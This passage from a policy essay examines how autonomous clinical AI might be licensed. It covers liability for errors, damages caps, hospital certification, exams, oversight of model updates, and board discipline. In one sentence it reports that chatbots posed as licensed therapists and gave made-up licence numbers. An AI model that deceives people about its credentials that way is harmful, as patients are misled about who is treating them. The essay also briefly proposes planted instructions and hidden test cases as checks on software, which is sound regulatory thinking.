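The federation's recommendations followed in December, calling for tighter oversight of AI that diagnoses conditions or renews prescriptions, and for standards at the level of a doctor's, according to Landi (2026), in *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI*. They have no effect until state boards adopt them, and some boards will need new powers first. The phrase "doctor-level" is also open to interpretation. A court can ask whether a careful doctor would have renewed a patient's prescription, whatever made the decision, but requiring software to take a doctor's examinations is much harder to justify.

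### Who pays for a mistake

In the earlier fictional case, a patient typed "spiro something" and later collapsed. The software had instructions to guess at unclear drug names, and the doctor approved the renewal in 12 seconds without seeing what the patient had typed.

Under Bressman and his co-authors' plan, the supervising doctor and her institution would be liable while the system held a restricted licence. This gives a hospital good reason to supervise closely, but it also puts the doctor most at risk when she relies on a screen that someone else designed.

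On 29 October the AMA published its own answer, a liability brief that Nonalgorithmic summarises. The brief would assign responsibility by "each party's authority, access to information, and ability to prevent or mitigate harm". The developer would be responsible for the instruction to guess, and the clinic for using the system with so little time for review. The doctor had the authority to stop the renewal, but her share would be small because she lacked the one fact that would have made her stop it.

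That result is fair to the doctor but harder on the patient, who may have to sue three parties, each of which can blame the other two. Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026) warns that patients may struggle to work out who is responsible when an AI decision harms them. A law could keep the AMA's division of liability but let the patient recover everything from one insured party, such as the clinic, which would then recover the others' shares from them.

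The Cicero bill would give the patient a single company to sue and hold that company to the standard of a prudent human provider. The company's medical director would not automatically be liable for the software's output. During the trial period, the bill would also cap non-economic damages, which cover pain and lost enjoyment of life, for a company in substantial compliance with the law. The cap wouldn't apply to gross negligence or worse, and each state would set the amount.

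Suppose the state capped damages for suffering at $250,000, and a jury awarded a patient $60,000 for hospital bills and $900,000 for suffering. She would receive $310,000 instead of $960,000. A patient of working age could also recover lost earnings in full, so the cap most affects retired people, who take many of the long-term drugs that these services renew. Supporters can reply that many states already cap the same damages for human doctors, and that a company facing unlimited claims might never offer its service in a poor rural county. This reply is sound if a state sets the same cap for companies and doctors.

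A fully autonomous service on a provisional licence must tell patients that the law may limit their damages. The same cap on damages applies to a supervised service, but a gap in the drafting leaves it with no duty to tell patients.

### Certificates and protected titles

Hospitals can act before any of these bills pass. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published joint guidance on the responsible use of AI and said a voluntary certification would follow. They recommended that hospitals have an AI policy, monitor the quality of their AI tools, assess them for bias, train staff and report safety events confidentially.

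Such a certificate covers how the hospital manages AI and does not authorize any software to treat patients. This is a limit, but accreditation has worked similarly for decades, and insurers or buyers can make a voluntary standard hard to refuse. A hospital could still collect the right documents without ever finding out how often its reviewers miss an error, unless the certifier requires that figure.

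Britain has approached the question through medical device rules. In 2024 its device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, started the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies work with the agency and the health service on problems such as how to monitor an AI product after launch. Taking part doesn't license a product. The health service can grant conditional permission for one task, which is close to a provisional licence for that function. In 2025 NICE, which advises the health service on treatments and technology, recommended three years' use of DERM, software for assessing suspected skin cancers, while hospitals collected more evidence.

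A government commission, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, has since proposed wider changes. Fitness to Practise News (2026) reported on its recommendations in September, in *AI healthcare regulation report highlights need for professional standards and clear accountability*. The emphasis on professional standards matters because device rules alone give a doctor little guidance on what to do when she disagrees with the software.

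Laws on professional titles are simpler. In 2025 reporters at 404 Media found user-made chatbots on Instagram that posed as licensed therapists and gave made-up licence numbers. A California law that took effect in January 2026 bars AI from appearing to hold a health care licence. Licensing boards can enforce it, and each use of a forbidden term counts as a separate violation. Oregon has barred AI from using nursing titles, and Nevada forbids companies from presenting AI as able to provide professional mental health care.

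These laws are easy to enforce, because an investigator needs only a screenshot. But a licensing scheme could create new confusion. The Cicero bill would have an autonomous service tell patients that it is an AI provider "licensed by" the state. Many people would probably assume that the state had tested the service as thoroughly as it tests doctors, but a company with an automatic provisional licence might not have passed any state test.

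### Does an examination predict anything?

Exams predict how well doctors perform. Bradley Gray and colleagues reported in 2024 that patients of newly qualified hospital doctors who scored in the top quarter on the internal medicine exam were about 8% less likely to die within a week of admission than patients of those who scored in the bottom quarter. An exam can't cover everything a doctor does, but knowledgeable people also tend to have qualities it doesn't test, such as diligence and the ability to notice that a patient looks ill.

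We can't assume the same connection in software. In several of Bean and colleagues' scenarios, models that did well on exam questions were little help to the people consulting them. Requiring a system to reach the median human score would exclude an incompetent one, but it wouldn't distinguish a good system from one that fails to ask about a new drug.

Supporters of the two academic plans can answer that the exam is only the entrance test and that supervised practice completes the assessment. This is a good answer, but it means the licence is only as reliable as the supervised stage. Bergman's "set patient volume" and having clinicians decide each case before they see the system's answer therefore matter more than the exam mark.

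The Cicero bill tests performance directly, which seems right in principle, but proving that software is as good as a prudent doctor takes many cases. Suppose doctors make a serious error in 1% of renewals and the software is exactly as good. To have an 80% chance of ruling out an error rate more than half a percentage point higher, a study would need about 6,200 renewals by doctors and as many by the software. Someone would also have to establish how often doctors make serious errors, which few clinics know. A director who had to decide on a few hundred cases could tell whether anything terrible had happened so far, but not whether the software was as good as a doctor.

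An exam designed for software would be more useful than one designed for people. It could include planted instructions and rare, dangerous cases, and repeat each question 20 times.

### When the software changes after the exam

A doctor's licence also stays valid as the doctor changes. Niteesh Choudhry and colleagues reviewed 62 studies in 2005 and found that in just over half of them, every measure of performance got worse as doctors gained years in practice. Licensing bodies tolerate this because the change is usually slow and affects only one doctor's patients. Replacing the language model in an AI system can immediately change the treatment of every patient the system helps treat.

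If a developer updates its system every month but has it tested only once a year, 11 of every 12 versions will be used to treat patients without having passed the test. Requiring a new licence for every version would solve this but could also delay urgent repairs. A company that discovers the "spiro something" fault should be able to fix it that afternoon.

Unlike a doctor, software can be retested overnight, so a regulator could keep 2,000 hidden cases and run them on each release. This would usually reveal a rise in the error rate from 2% to 3%, but not a change in how often a very rare error occurs. The regulator would need to replace the cases regularly, because each run sends them to the company's servers, where a developer could learn from them.

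The size of a change should also decide how much of the system's existing permission carries over. Correcting a spelling mistake in a message to patients needs only a log entry. Changing a blood pressure cut-off requires testing on the hidden cases. Replacing the underlying model is closer to bringing in a new doctor, so a clinician should again approve each decision until the service has built up a new record.

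Existing proposals only partly cover this. Under the Cicero bill, a service must stay within the technical specifications the company submitted, so a major change could put it outside its licence. But the company may not control its supplier's changes to the model, so a licence could also require a fixed model version. The company would then sometimes have to use an older model than its competitors.

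### Discipline without a wrongdoer

Nonalgorithmic objects that a doctor's licence binds a person whom a board can question and discipline, while the Cicero licence binds a company. A board can ask a doctor what she was thinking and judge whether she has understood her mistake. It can't do this with software, and questioning the company's lawyer is a poor substitute.

The best reply is that boards discipline doctors mainly to protect future patients, and software is easier to correct than a person because one repair fixes every copy. Bressman et al. propose letting a board put a system on probation or demand a patch, and publishing a database of disciplined models with the plans for correcting them. The discipline of doctors is also a weak standard to beat. In Public Citizen's ranking for 2019 to 2021, the strictest state board took fewer than two serious actions a year for every 1,000 doctors.

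Deterrence still matters for the choices people make before anything goes wrong, such as whether to spend another month testing, but the penalty has to be large enough for a company to notice. The Cicero bill gives $1 million per incident and $3 million in total as an example of suitable malpractice cover. The total works out to $1,500 a patient for a doctor with 2,000 patients, but only $30 a patient for a service with 100,000. The bill requires the state to take the number of patients into account, and a state that copied the example figure without adjusting it would leave most victims of a repeated fault without cover.

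Suspending a licence may be too drastic to use. Withdrawing a prescribing service from 100,000 patients would leave some without tablets that week, so a regulator would hesitate to do it. A licence that allows partial restrictions is easier to enforce. For example, the regulator could require doctors to approve prescriptions for one group of drugs again while the rest of the service carried on.

A company might also close a disciplined service and relaunch the same system under another name. American medical boards had this problem with disciplined doctors who moved between states, which is why a national databank now records discipline. A register for AI would have to list the underlying model and its version as well as the brand, so that other services built on the same model could check for the same fault. Someone inside the company should also have the power to stop the service and a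 personal stake in using that power. English law firms already have such a person, a named solicitor who answers for the software.

### Do boards protect patients or doctors?

The Cicero Institute wrote its two-thirds rule to stop licensing boards from protecting incumbents, and there is some evidence to support that concern. After shops in North Carolina began whitening teeth for less than dentists charged, the state's dental board, made up mostly of practising dentists, sent dozens of letters telling them to stop. In 2015 the US Supreme Court held that a board controlled by people active in the market is immune from competition law only if the state actively supervises it. Morris Kleiner and colleagues found in 2016 that stricter limits on nurse practitioners raised the price of a child's check-up by between 3% and 16%, with no visible gain in quality.

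Doctors also have a stake in this dispute. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reported that the AMA insists humans must stay in the loop and can't be replaced. If software ever renewed prescriptions as safely as doctors do, a rule that kept doctors in every decision would make patients pay more and wait longer without protecting them.

The Utah board that asked the state to suspend Doctronic's trial has an interest in the outcome, but its objections may still be right. It gave clinical reasons that anyone could examine, such as the need to reconsider a dose. Slides from its later work, published by the State of Utah, list practical gaps: no framework for an AI system's competence, scope or oversight, and no standard way to report near misses. The slides also mention a licensing model with a defined scope and supervised deployment, which the board would have had little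 reason to include if it only wanted to keep competitors out.

The companies also have interests, and the bill favours them. It requires substantial evidence before any new limit is placed on a service, and because evidence of danger usually comes from treating patients, some patients must be harmed first. The bill also forbids every other licensing board to restrict doctors' reliance on a licensed service, which would prevent the people most likely to see the injuries from acting on them.

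A better board would include clinicians without giving them a majority, and would require as many votes to tighten a rule as to loosen it. It would also publish the results behind each decision so that outsiders could judge whether a refusal protected patients or doctors' incomes.

### Why legal AI has no licence of its own

England and Utah grant authorisations for legal AI to organisations. Neither requires the software to pass an examination or gives the model its own professional status.

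There is less demand for such a licence in England, where a company can already sell general legal advice without authorisation and a solicitor can use software under her own authorisation. In the United States, a licence would open a market that unlicensed-practice rules now close. But state supreme courts largely control who may practise law there. If a legislature passed a version of the Cicero bill for law, the state's supreme court could strike it down for intruding on that power.

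The closest model may be the narrow licences that some states give to people who aren't lawyers. Utah's licensed paralegal practitioners can help clients with certain family, eviction and debt cases after meeting education, experience and examination requirements. A licence for software could be just as narrow. It might cover claims for unpaid invoices, exclude any case with a counterclaim, and depend on how many of the software's claims the courts reject as defective. A regulator could get that number from court records within a year, but no one could do the same for a system that offers to answer any legal question.
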